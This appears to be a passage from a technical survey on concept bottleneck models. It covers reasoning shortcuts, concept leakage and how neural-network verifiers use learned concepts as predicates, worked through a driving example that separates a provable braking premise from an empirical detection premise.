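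Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case they must cover every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 2.1 million combinations, though traffic rules and common sense exclude many. Disentanglement requires finding each object in the image first, and the tools for this make mistakes. Some rules, such as addition, can't be tightened without changing the task.

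The harm a shortcut does also depends on which concepts it confuses. Mistaking a stop sign for a red light usually matters less than mistaking a pedestrian for a red light, but the counts give all shortcuts equal weight. The introduction suggests labelling the high-stakes concepts first, and lists developing methods that account for this harm as an open problem.

### When the model learns the rules too

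An ordinary CBM learns its head from data, which allows more shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study CBMs that learn both the concepts and the head without concept labels. They call a model's concepts and rules a joint reasoning shortcut if together they fit the training labels perfectly but don't match the true concepts and rules.

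This definition does not depend on the concepts' names. Since no labels identify the concepts, the researchers accept any reordering of the concepts and any renaming of their values, provided that the head undoes the change. The driving model with swapped concepts is therefore correct under this definition.

In the driving example, 216 combinations of a concept map and a learned rule get every label right. Eight of them count as correct, because there are two ways to order the concepts and four ways to choose which values mean "present". The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 ordinary shortcuts under the fixed rule. For a task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

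They also prove when a model must recover the true concepts and rules:

- Each image determines its true concepts, and these determine the label.
- No joint shortcut with definite concept values exists.
- The head can't raise a label's probability by spreading its bets over concept combinations that lead to different labels.
- The model fits the label distribution as well as possible.

The same result holds for fixed rules, where the concepts must also match their names. A related theorem in the introduction covers imperfect models that apply one network to each of k separate objects. Suppose that giving all k objects the same concept value produces a different label for each value. Then the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error. For the sum of two digits, a label error of 1% would therefore allow a concept error on the order of 10%.

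Experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues show how much these conditions matter. Their CBM had no concept labels, so they matched its concepts to the true ones after training. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Task | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits (no joint shortcuts) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Three classes of simple 3D scenes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

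The CBM recovered almost everything when the task had no joint shortcuts and very little when it had many. Even though DeepProbLog had the correct rule from the start, it reached a concept F1 of only 0.43 on the second task and 0.25 on the third.

The researchers then removed all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one from the second task's training data. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reporting 1 for each odd digit and 0 for each even digit, then subtracting the second value from the first. On a new pair such as 2 and 3, this gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

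| Labels for the concepts | Training the head on true concepts | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone were not enough, because the head could still learn the wrong rule from its training pairs. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rule had an F1 of only 0.69 when applied to the true concepts of new pairs. Reconstruction and entropy penalties improved neither the concepts nor the rules. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones, reduced collapse but had little other effect.

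### Why removing leakage doesn't fix the meaning

The remedies for leakage don't solve this problem on their own. Rounding has no effect on the swapped driving model, whose scores are already 0 or 1. The information penalty by Almudévar and colleagues would correct the swap only because it pulls each score towards a target set by the concept's label. Without that label, the penalty would not determine which information belongs to "pedestrian" and which to "red light".

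Concept labels don't determine what a variable means if they fail to separate the concept from its alternatives. CUB's species-level labels, for example, let a model predict wing and tail concepts from a bird's head. Similarly, if a driving dataset had pedestrians at every red light and nowhere else, a model could have perfect concept accuracy and no measurable leakage even if its "pedestrian" variable responded only to the light.

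## How do verification methods use learned concepts as predicates?

A neural-network verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that defines unsafe outputs. It either finds a counterexample, which is an input that meets the first condition and produces an unsafe output, or proves that none exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that a verifier can find an exact solution when the network and both conditions are piecewise linear. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that someone tries, a proof covers every input that meets the condition.

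Suppose a small driving head computes s = 2 · obstacle + 2 · red light − 1 from two scores between 0 and 1, and brakes when s is above zero. The verifier checks the rule that the car brakes whenever the obstacle score is at least 0.6. A pair of scores would violate this rule if the obstacle score were at least 0.6 and s ≤ 0. The smallest possible s under the rule's condition is 2 · 0.6 + 0 − 1 = 0.2, so the rule holds for all the infinitely many pairs of scores it covers. If the threshold were 0.4 instead, s could fall to −0.2, and the verifier could return an obstacle score of 0.4 with a red-light score of 0 as a counterexample.

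A real network computes thousands of such sums and usually replaces negative results with zero. Some verifiers turn every neuron into a constraint and search for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Others compute bounds that enclose every possible output, which is faster but can fail to prove a true rule if the bounds are loose.

For images, the hard part is writing the input condition. "Every pixel is within 0.01 of its value in this photograph" is easy to write, but "a stop sign is in view" is not. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the condition would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. Anyone who could write that condition could program a detector without machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the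 same point about specifying correctness in general. Researchers have therefore used a learned model to detect whether the concept is present.

### A second network in the specification

Xie and colleagues train a second network, g, to detect the concept, and call it a specification network. If f is the network that drives the car, the rule becomes:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier encodes both networks and searches for an image x on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything but "decelerate". The researchers built it on Marabou, an existing verifier that they had to extend to handle several networks at once.

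They tested a simpler version of the rule, that f outputs class c whenever g detects c, on handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign. The rule had to hold for every possible image, including random noise. To keep the problem manageable, they used 16-by-16-pixel traffic signs and tiny networks, with three hidden layers of 12 neurons in f and three of five neurons in g. On the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. On the traffic signs, it proved the rule for every network.

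The traffic-sign result is surprising for a rule that has to hold even on noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains it. Another possible explanation is that some specification networks rarely or never output "yes", since an if–then rule is automatically true when its first half is false. The paper does not report how often these networks output "yes" or how accurate they were.

A second problem with rules about all possible images is that the counterexamples are often meaningless noise. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and reproduces unfamiliar images poorly. The rule then applies only to images that the autoencoder reproduces well. In a test on digits, the counterexamples then looked like digits. But with this change, a learned model also determines which images the proof covers.

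Xie and colleagues say that their method requires an adequate specification network g. They recommend training g on different data from that used for f, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks. The proof only relates the two networks' outputs, so if both overlook a stop sign covered in stickers, the verifier will not report a problem.

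### Directions in an embedding space

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take their concepts from CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors that point in similar directions when they match. To represent "metallic", they average the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The closer an image's vector is to this direction, the stronger the concept. They then verify statements such as:

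predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

This means that whenever the classifier predicts "truck", "wheels" is stronger than "ears".

A proof about CLIP's whole image network would be too expensive. Mangal and colleagues instead fit a linear map from the classifier's own embedding w, a list of 512 numbers, to CLIP's space: z = Mw + d. The strength of a concept with direction q is the cosine of the angle between z and q:

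z · q / (‖z‖ ‖q‖)

Comparing two concepts for the same image cancels ‖z‖ and leaves a linear inequality. The classifier's head is also a single linear layer, so a standard solver could check each statement within seconds.

The proofs cover boxes in the classifier's embedding space. For each of the embedding's 512 numbers, a box spans the range from the lowest to the highest value in a group of images. The researchers tried all images classified as trucks, then only the correctly classified ones, then smaller groups with similar patterns of neuron activity. The largest violations shrank as the boxes did, and different small boxes satisfied different statements. The only boxes in which every statement held contained a single point. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to combinations of values that a box includes but no photograph produces.

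They say their proofs are sound only relative to the way CLIP represents the concepts, so they tested that representation on RIVAL10. This dataset has about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes. They wrote 522 comparisons that should hold for a given class, such as "wheels > wings" for trucks, and counted how often each held on test images of that class. The rates they show for trucks and cars were high, except for truck comparisons involving "text". They then tried to verify only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images.

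This test cannot distinguish a "wheels" direction from a "truck" direction, since both would be stronger than "wings" on photographs of trucks. RIVAL10 includes separate attribute labels for each image, so one could check whether "wheels" gets weaker when a truck's wheels are out of view. Mangal and colleagues, however, present it as an advantage that their test does not need such labels.

The linear map adds another source of error. It reproduces CLIP's vectors fairly well, with an R² of 0.786, but in one example the classifier labelled a plane as a ship while CLIP labelled it correctly. The classifier's embedding was still closest to "ship" after being mapped into CLIP's space. The concepts used in the proof can therefore reflect errors in the network being verified.

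### Probes on the network's own layers

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) look for concepts inside the network under test. They leave an object detector unchanged and attach small probes to its hidden layers. They train the probes on labelled examples to mark the pixels that show an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle. Their main rule is that a body part belongs to a person. If a probe marks an arm where the detector reports nobody, the detector may have missed someone.

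The rule uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. One version gives "if a, then b" the truth value 1 − a + ab. If "arm" is 0.9 and "person" is 0.2 at some pixel, then "if arm, then person" has a truth value of 0.28, and the alarm is the remaining 0.72. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the alarm is 0.36. Rounding the concept values to 0 or 1 first would make both cases complete violations.

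The method checks one image at a time, and can do so while the detector is running. Despite the paper's title, it does not prove anything about a region of inputs. Schwalbe and colleagues tested it on two detectors with everyday photographs, counting an image as faulty if the detector missed a large enough patch of a person. The best AUC for finding faulty images was 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.70 for EfficientDet, where guessing gives 0.5. Fuzzy logic improved on rounding by only 0.01 to 0.03.

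They also highlight a setting for EfficientDet that catches at least 98% of faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. The paper's other scores suggest that more than half of the images were faulty for this detector, so an alarm on every image would do almost as well.

The probes were rough. At the standard threshold, the overlap between the marked and true areas ranged from 0.06 for ankles to 0.42 for eyes, where 1 is perfect. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that biased examples or a poor internal representation can produce wrong concepts, and that a broken rule is not always a detection error. They also warn that rules about anatomy contain human assumptions, which could make the safety guarantees unfair.

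Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use similar probes to search for counterexamples. They start from an image that the network handles correctly and look for the smallest change that breaks a rule such as:

red ∧ octagonal ⟹ stop sign

An ordinary attack succeeds when the network no longer detects a stop sign, even if the attack works by making the sign look less red. Here, the network must miss the stop sign while the probes still detect "red" and "octagonal". The search can also find errors that leave the label unchanged, such as an image that the network classifies as a stop sign although the probe no longer detects an octagon. Fuzzy truth values change smoothly enough for existing attack methods to work on the whole rule.

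Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of outputs that count as a successful attack is never larger than for an ordinary attack. They expect this to make the search more efficient, but having fewer valid targets could also make one harder to find. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. A counterexample would not show which part had failed, since the change might have turned the sign grey without the "red" probe detecting it. Failing to find a counterexample would not prove the rule, though the paper outlines how more exact methods could use the probes.

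### Concepts selected as evidence

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) uses "verifier" in a different sense, to mean a network that evaluates evidence. A pretrained concept extractor turns an image into concept scores. One network, Merlin, selects a few scores that support the right class, and another, Morgana, selects a few meant to mislead. A third, Arthur, predicts the class from the selected scores alone, or abstains. After training, the model uses only Merlin's selections.

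Morgana is there to keep Merlin and Arthur from developing a code that ignores the scores. Suppose Arthur learned to answer "cat" whenever Merlin selected "fur" and "dog" whenever Merlin selected "tail", whatever the scores were. Merlin and Arthur would always be right, but Morgana could select "tail" for a cat and make Arthur answer "dog". Training against Morgana pushes Arthur to use the scores.

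Turan and colleagues report completeness, which is how often Arthur is right when given Merlin's selection, and soundness, which is how often Arthur is right or declines to answer when given Morgana's selection. CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes, and COCOLogic contains photographs whose classes follow logical rules.

| Dataset | Completeness | Soundness | Accuracy of a CBM with a non-linear head |
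|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.9% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.9% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.3% | 99.99% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 99.9% | 69.0% |
| COCOLogic | 75.4% | 97.9% | 70.1% |

These are averages over test images, and a stronger opponent than the trained Morgana might fool Arthur more often. Soundness can also be high because Arthur often declines to answer. An earlier version of the game that selected pixels had 96% soundness on CIFAR-100 but only 15% completeness.

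The comparison with CBMs is uneven on the three photographic datasets because the new method selects from a full list of CLIP similarity scores, while the CBM gets a sparser encoding from the same source. On CLEVR-Hans, where both use the same encoding, they are about equally accurate.

The method does come with a mathematical guarantee, a lower bound on how much information Merlin's selection carries about whether an image belongs to a given class:

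information ≥ H(Y) − H_b(precision)

Precision is the chance that another image with the same values for the selected concepts agrees on class membership, and H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If half the images belong to the class and precision is 0.99, the selected concepts carry at least 0.92 bits of information about class membership, out of a possible 1. But deriving precision from the measured error rates requires two quantities that nobody can generally estimate from data. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation, not something their experiments measure. They also acknowledge that the extractor's concepts may differ from what experts mean by the same terms.

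### Guarantees for a whole concept bottleneck model

A CBM should be easier to verify than an ordinary network because its concepts are already variables, but direct verification of CBMs seems rare. Fang and colleagues call their CBM verifiable because a person can inspect which image regions a concept depends on, but this inspection is not a formal proof.

The closest work appears to be *Interpretable but Fragile?* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), which certifies that small changes to an image will not change a CBM's predicted label. It uses randomized smoothing, in which a classifier processes many randomly altered versions of an input and the most common answer wins. If the winner's lead is large enough, no change below a certain size can overturn it. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, that size is:

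R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of the top two answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.128. The researchers estimated the shares from 1,000 samples, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Zhang and colleagues add the noise inside an image generator instead of to the pixels. Some of this noise slightly varies the generator's input, and some flips named concepts in one of its layers. For concept flips, the certificate gives the number of flips that cannot change the label. Those concepts belong to the generator, so the certificate does not establish any rule about the CBM's own concept scores.

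On birds, the CBM generally had smaller certified distances than an ordinary classifier for changes to the generator's input. It had no consistent advantage for flipped concepts. On RIVAL10, both models were too stable for the test to distinguish them. All the images were artificial, and the researchers kept only those on which the two classifiers agreed.

Verification software is becoming better suited to such questions. The first version of VNN-LIB, a common language for verification queries, allowed only one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds support for several networks and for hidden layers. A query could therefore refer to a specification network or to a CBM's concept layer, although the paper does not mention this use. The new version also requires users to declare each network's number type, because verifiers often assume exact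 arithmetic while real networks round their calculations.

### How leakage could affect each predicate

Each method relies on a different source for its concepts. None of these studies appears to have measured leakage in its predicates, so the last column is inferred from earlier results on concept models.

| Method | Source of the concept | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A separate network | Evidence from the wrong part of the image |
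| Mangal and colleagues | CLIP directions, mapped from the classifier's embedding | A direction that follows the class instead of the concept |
| Schwalbe and colleagues; Dankworth and Schwalbe | Probes on hidden layers | A score that partly reflects the object the network detects |
| Turan and colleagues | Scores from a pretrained extractor | Extra information about the class, which Arthur can use |

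Leakage is most directly relevant to the Neural Concept Verifier, the only one of these methods with a head that predicts the class from the concept scores. Its extractor stays fixed, so joint training cannot make it encode extra class information in the scores. But Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in digit models whose concept predictor had never received the task labels. On photographs, Arthur receives 32 real-valued scores, which can carry a lot of extra information. Such leakage would raise completeness, which measures only whether Arthur gets the class right. One could test for this by rounding the selected scores, retraining Arthur and measuring completeness again.

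In the other three rows, the network under test never uses the concept score, so it cannot learn to read extra information from it as a CBM's label predictor can. Extra information in the score could still make a rule hold for the wrong reason. Suppose the "arm" probe responds partly to the detector's evidence for a whole person. When the detector misses someone, the probe would tend to miss the arm as well, and the alarm meant to catch the error would not go off. Schwalbe and colleagues trained their probes on labels for individual pixels, which should limit this problem more than CUB's species-level labels do.

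The CLIP directions are a greater concern because scores in models that had learned from CLIP fell only slightly when Jeon and colleagues blacked out the relevant part of an image. Nobody has repeated that test on the directions that Mangal and colleagues used, but RIVAL10 would allow it, since it also marks where attributes appear in each image.

A specification network outputs only "yes" or "no", so small differences between scores cannot matter. The bird models whose parts Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez exchanged suggest a different risk, that two networks could agree because both learned the same wrong cue. If f and g shared such a cue, the verifier could prove that they agree even when both respond to the pole instead of the sign. Training g on different data, as Xie and colleagues recommend, helps only if the new data lacks the cue.

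## When does a proof about a variable named "obstacle" hold of obstacles?

A verifier would return the same proof if an engineer renamed the "obstacle" score to "G0034". The theorem would become "if G0034 is at least 0.6, the car brakes", and would still hold for the network. Linking the theorem to real obstacles therefore requires something besides the proof.

The name G0034 comes from *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 essay by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott complained that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what the program should demonstrate. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it implements part of understanding. McDermott called names like "UNDERSTAND" "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a review also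 titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that they describe what programmers would like a program to do instead of what it does, and adds that McDermott admitted to using them himself.

Another of McDermott's examples is a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the token HAPPINESS to the token STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program looks much less impressive. *Truly Part of You*, from the Sequences, replaces every name with a random symbol, after which nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

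A CBM's variables are more closely tied to what they name. The "obstacle" score depends on camera images, and training pushed it towards labels that people supplied. Someone who lost the name could run the model on labelled photographs and look for the concept that best matches the score. But the recovered name would be only as reliable as those labels. With CUB's species-level labels, the search could return "white tail" for a score that mostly reflects the bird's head.

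*Wishful mnemonics* (2023) connects McDermott's complaint with a later one by Phil Agre, who wrote in 1997 that AI researchers aim to build systems whose workings people can narrate with words such as "reasoning" and "planning". Agre did not think the researchers were deceiving anyone on purpose. In their introduction to reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues explain that people trust the names because a symbol in ordinary logic programming means what the programmer intends. People expect the same when a neural network supplies the symbol's value, although reasoning shortcuts can violate that expectation.

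### When a person can name a variable

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso describe when a person can safely apply one of their own words to a variable inside a machine. They imagine a person who has one knob for each concept they understand. In a driving model, one knob might add or remove an obstacle on the road, and another might change the traffic light. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the model's variables. If exactly one variable changes with the obstacle knob, the person can call that variable "obstacle".

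A proof about a variable named "obstacle" holds of obstacles if the model meets two conditions, together called alignment. Each named variable M must have the form M = μ(G, N), where G is a single human concept and N is random noise independent of everything else.

- **Isolation:** as long as the concept stays the same, changing anything else in the scene has no effect on the variable.
- **Monotonicity:** as the concept increases, the variable's average value always rises or always falls.

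Isolation is not enough, because a variable could depend only on the distance to the nearest obstacle and still be 0.3 at 10 metres, 0.9 at 20 metres and 0.1 at 30 metres. A person changing the distance would struggle to predict the variable's next value.

Leakage breaks isolation. The "obstacle" score rises from 0.02 on an empty motorway to 0.20 at an empty junction, even though the obstacle factor has not changed. The researchers prove that aligned variables cannot leak. They also argue that variables with no leakage about a label contain no information about the factors behind that label, but this argument reverses a standard inequality. If braking depends on a traffic light's colour, for example, a score could encode the light's height without revealing anything about braking.

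Alignment does not guarantee that the existing names are right. The definition allows the variables to come in any order, so the driving model that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" is aligned. A person with the knobs would notice the swap and exchange the names, but without the knobs they would have to trust the names the rules had already given the variables.

The researchers don't think alignment has to be perfect. People communicate well without fully agreeing on what words mean, and a model that sorts apples by ripeness can explain its output even if its "blue" is badly misaligned, as long as "blue" never appears in an explanation. This tolerance is better suited to explanations than to a rule that has to hold in every case.

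### The guarantee needs two premises

The guarantee that an engineer wants is "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes". It follows from two separate claims:

- **Braking premise:** whenever the obstacle score is at least τ, the head brakes, whatever the other scores are.
- **Detection premise:** whenever there is an obstacle in the car's way, the obstacle score is at least τ.

Both premises must use the same threshold τ. The braking premise concerns a function from numbers to an action, so a verifier can prove it. The detection premise concerns roads and cameras as well as the network, so nobody can derive it from the network's weights alone.

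Xie and colleagues verify that the car decelerates whenever a second network detects a stop sign, which is a braking premise. They also require the second network to be adequate, which is the matching detection premise, but they leave that to whoever supplies the network.

One of the two claims can be true while the other is false. For example, suppose a car has a single concept, "obstacle", with score s, and brakes when 10s − 7 is above zero.

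| Scene | Score s | 10s − 7 | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.05 | −6.5 | no |
| Parked car in the lane | 0.65 | −0.5 | no |
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 2.5 | yes |

An engineer who rounds the scores at 0.5 finds that the model detects every obstacle and never reports one on an empty road. The engineer then checks the rule on the two values a yes-or-no concept can take. At s = 1 the sum is 3 and the car brakes, and at s = 0 the sum is −7 and the car drives on. The concept predictor and the head both pass these checks, but the car still drives into parked cars.

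Both checks are correct, but the engineer tested the head on a score of 1, while the head receives 0.65 for a parked car. A verifier that searches all scores from 0.5 to 1 finds the fault, since the sum falls to −2 at s = 0.5.

The engineer might respond by raising the threshold until the proof succeeds:

| Threshold τ | Lowest value of 10s − 7 from τ to 1 | Braking premise | Detection premise |
|---|---|---|---|
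| 0.50 | −2.0 | false | true |
| 0.65 | −0.5 | false | true |
| 0.70 | 0.0 | false | false |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | true | false |

At τ = 0.75 the verifier reports success, but the theorem no longer applies to parked cars because the detection premise is false, which the verifier can't detect. No threshold makes both premises true, since the braking premise holds only when τ is above 0.7 and the detection premise only when τ is at most 0.65.

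The engineer has to change the model to repair the car. If the head brakes when 10s − 6 is above zero, both premises hold at τ = 0.65. Rounding each score at 0.5 before it reaches the head also works, because a parked car then produces a 1. Checking only 0 and 1 is then a complete proof, since the head can't receive anything else.

Independent training would not prevent this fault, even though it keeps the head from learning a code. A head trained only on true concept values has never received a score of 0.65, and its training data does not determine what it should do with one.

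### What leakage spoils

The studies of leakage do not seem to address which formal guarantees it affects. The answer below is an inference from the two premises, not a published result.

If both premises hold over the full range of scores, the one-way guarantee holds however much leakage there is. The proof covers every score from τ to 1 and every value of the other scores, so extra information can't produce a combination that it leaves out. For example, the "obstacle" score with a CTL of 0.62 was 0.95 with an obstacle, 0.30 with only a red light and 0.05 with neither. Suppose the head brakes when 10s − 2 is above zero, where s is this score. If τ = 0.9, every obstacle scores at least τ, and 10s − 2 is at least 7 for any such score, so the car always brakes for obstacles.

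The score fails isolation, so alignment is not necessary for this guarantee. Alignment is not sufficient either, because monotonicity only concerns averages, and noise in an aligned variable could still push one obstacle in a hundred below the threshold.

The guarantee does depend on checking the full range, and not only the combinations of scores that appeared in test images.

Several other uses of the variable fail in the same car:

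Treating the score as true or false can miss cases where the car brakes without an obstacle. Checking only scores of 0 and 1 gives sums of −2 and 8, which seems to prove that the car brakes if and only if there is an obstacle. The "only if" half is false because at a red light with a clear road, the score is 0.30, the sum is 1 and the car brakes.

Suppose an engineer replaces the obstacle detector with a perfect one that outputs 1 for an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The car still brakes for obstacles, but it now drives through red lights, because the old score was the head's only source of information about the lights. An imperfect replacement could also break the obstacle guarantee. The braking premise still holds because it concerns only the head, but someone has to establish the detection premise again for the new detector.

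Swapping parts between trained models can reveal this kind of dependence. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez reduced it by training one concept predictor with five heads at once, each given a different random selection of the scores. With weak concept supervision (λ = 0.1) on their artificial images, this raised post-swap accuracy from 26% to 49%.

Suppose a new rule reuses the symbol to let the car cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, and it applies whenever the score is above 0.2, the value at which the head brakes. At a red light with a clear road, the score is 0.30, so the rule lets the car cross the line even though there is no obstacle. The detection premise rules out missed obstacles but not false alarms. It can support rules that make the car more cautious when there is an obstacle, but a rule that permits something only when there is an obstacle needs the converse, that a high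 score always means an obstacle. A reasoning shortcut can fail under a new rule in the same way, as the ambulance example showed.

When the car stops at the red light, the only concept available to explain the decision is "obstacle", even though there is no obstacle. Marconato and colleagues describe the same failure in a car that reports pedestrians as red lights, so it stops correctly for a pedestrian but gives the wrong reason.

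Statements about what would have happened otherwise are also unreliable. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives the example of a metal whose temperature affects its colour. If a model stores the two as unconnected variables, changing its "temperature" leaves its "colour" the same, although heating the metal would change both. In a driving model, setting "obstacle" to 0 does not reproduce what the camera would record without the obstacle. Removing a lorry, for instance, might reveal a red light behind it.

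### Evidence for the detection premise

The most direct evidence is a count of misses. An engineer collects images that contain an obstacle, runs the concept predictor on each, and counts how many scores fall below τ. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

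| Independent tests without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

One miss in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%. Even a 0.10% miss rate may be too high for a car. At that rate, a car that encountered 20 obstacles a day would miss one about every 50 days, although the true rate could be much lower than the bound.

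The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Video frames from the same drive are not, because a car that misses a grey van in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If 3,000 frames come from ten drives, and the car gets either all or none of the frames in each drive right, the engineer has only ten independent tests and a bound of 26%.

The bound applies only to the mixture of scenes the engineer sampled. If 30 of the 3,000 obstacles were people in wheelchairs, the bound for wheelchair users alone is 9.5%. If every image came from a dry summer, the test gives no bound for snow.

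The engineer must also count misses at the threshold that the proof uses. In the parked-car example, a test at τ = 0.5 finds no misses, while a test at τ = 0.75 counts every parked car as a miss. Published concept accuracies are usually computed from scores rounded at 0.5, so they can't simply be combined with a proof that uses another threshold.

Once the braking premise is proved, the bound on missed obstacles is also a bound on failures to brake. But for one fixed model and one rule, the engineer could have obtained the same bound without a proof, by running the whole model on the 3,000 images and counting how often it failed to brake.

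The proof is useful when the head changes. An engineer who retrains the head can prove the braking premise again and keep the evidence about detection, as long as the concept predictor and the threshold stay the same. Without a proof, the engineer has to test the new head on images. If they keep adjusting the head until it passes on the same 3,000 images, those images are no longer an independent test. One set of detection tests can also support many rules, provided that each rule has its own proof and requires only that the model misses no obstacles.

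Counting misses does not show why the model succeeds. Suppose the score mostly responds to the brake lights of cars ahead, which usually come on when something is in the way. The model could pass 3,000 tests in traffic and then miss a fallen tree on an empty road. To find this out, someone has to vary the input deliberately, for example by photographing the same road with and without a tree, or by editing a photograph.

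*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* recommends a measure that holds a concept fixed, forces the other factors to different values, and records how far the variable's distribution moves. It uses the worst case over the other factors, which is closer to what the detection premise requires than an average over ordinary test images. But the detection premise requires only that the score stay above τ, and a score that moves between 0.90 and 0.99 does so even though it fails isolation.

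A verifier can establish small parts of the detection premise. For one photograph that a person has labelled as containing an obstacle, it could prove that no pixel change smaller than a certain size lowers the score below τ. Xie and colleagues call properties like this local, and those that cover every possible input global. They argue that the most useful guarantee would lie between the two and cover the kinds of images the network will actually receive. That set is hard to define mathematically.

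### Which tests bear on which premise

The tests in the CBM literature had other purposes, but most of them provide some evidence for one of the two premises.

A shuffling test by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also checks the head. They gave heads trained on CUB the true concept values but randomly changed which concept went to which input. Accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.5%, so the heads depend on which concepts are present, not just how many.

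| Test | Bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier on all scores from τ to 1 | Braking | Covers the head only |
| Rule check on scores of 0 and 1 | Braking | Complete only if the head receives rounded scores |
| Correcting concepts by hand | Braking | Usually tries only 0 and 1, on test images |
| Shuffling the concepts | Braking | Measures average accuracy, not every case |
| Concept accuracy | Detection | Mixes misses with false alarms |
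| Counting misses on individually labelled images | Detection | Covers only the kinds of scenes in the sample |
| Masking, blurring or locating parts | Detection | Shows what the score depends on, not how often it misses |
| Edited images that change one feature | Detection | Depends on how realistic the edits are |
| Counting possible reasoning shortcuts | Detection | Shows which wrong meanings fit the task, not which one the model learned |
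| Leakage scores such as CTL and ICL | Reuse and explanation | A low score does not rule out missed obstacles |
| Swapping parts between models | Replacing the detector | Models can share the same wrong cue |

Concept accuracy can be especially misleading when obstacles are rare. If 5% of frames contain an obstacle, a model with 97% concept accuracy could miss it in 60% of those frames.

Leakage scores are not direct evidence for either premise. A concept score that leaks can satisfy the detection premise, as the example with a CTL of 0.62 did, and a hard concept score with no leakage can violate it by missing obstacles at random.

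### How much evidence is enough?

One view is that concept supervision is enough for practical use. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* grants that there is no more direct way than supervision to steer a model towards the intended meanings. Supervised models also do fairly well on the usual measures. The joint CBMs that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained on CUB had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on images labelled with and without a concept) of 0.91 across the 112 concepts, and no concept scored below 0.6.

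This is probably good enough for sorting bird photographs, but it isn't for a braking rule, where a balanced accuracy of 0.91 would mean missing 9% of obstacles if the two error rates were equal. Supervision can't separate a concept from something that always accompanies it in the training data, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also point out.

Another view requires only that the model respond correctly when a person changes a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga comes close to this view in defending benign leakage, but also judges a model by its accuracy and the quality of its concepts. Testing the response to such changes is practical because it checks the operation users perform, and it can expose codes that concept accuracy does not reveal.

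But correcting a score tests how the model's variable affects the label, whereas turning one of the imagined knobs tests how the scene affects the variable. In the parked-car model, the car brakes whenever someone sets "obstacle" to 1 and drives on whenever someone sets it to 0, but it still drives into parked cars when no one corrects the score.

It can be enough for a model to behave well when its concepts are corrected, if a person checks every concept before the model acts. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the X-ray and set each concept, so the head only has to use those values properly, but nobody checks a car's concepts before it acts in traffic.

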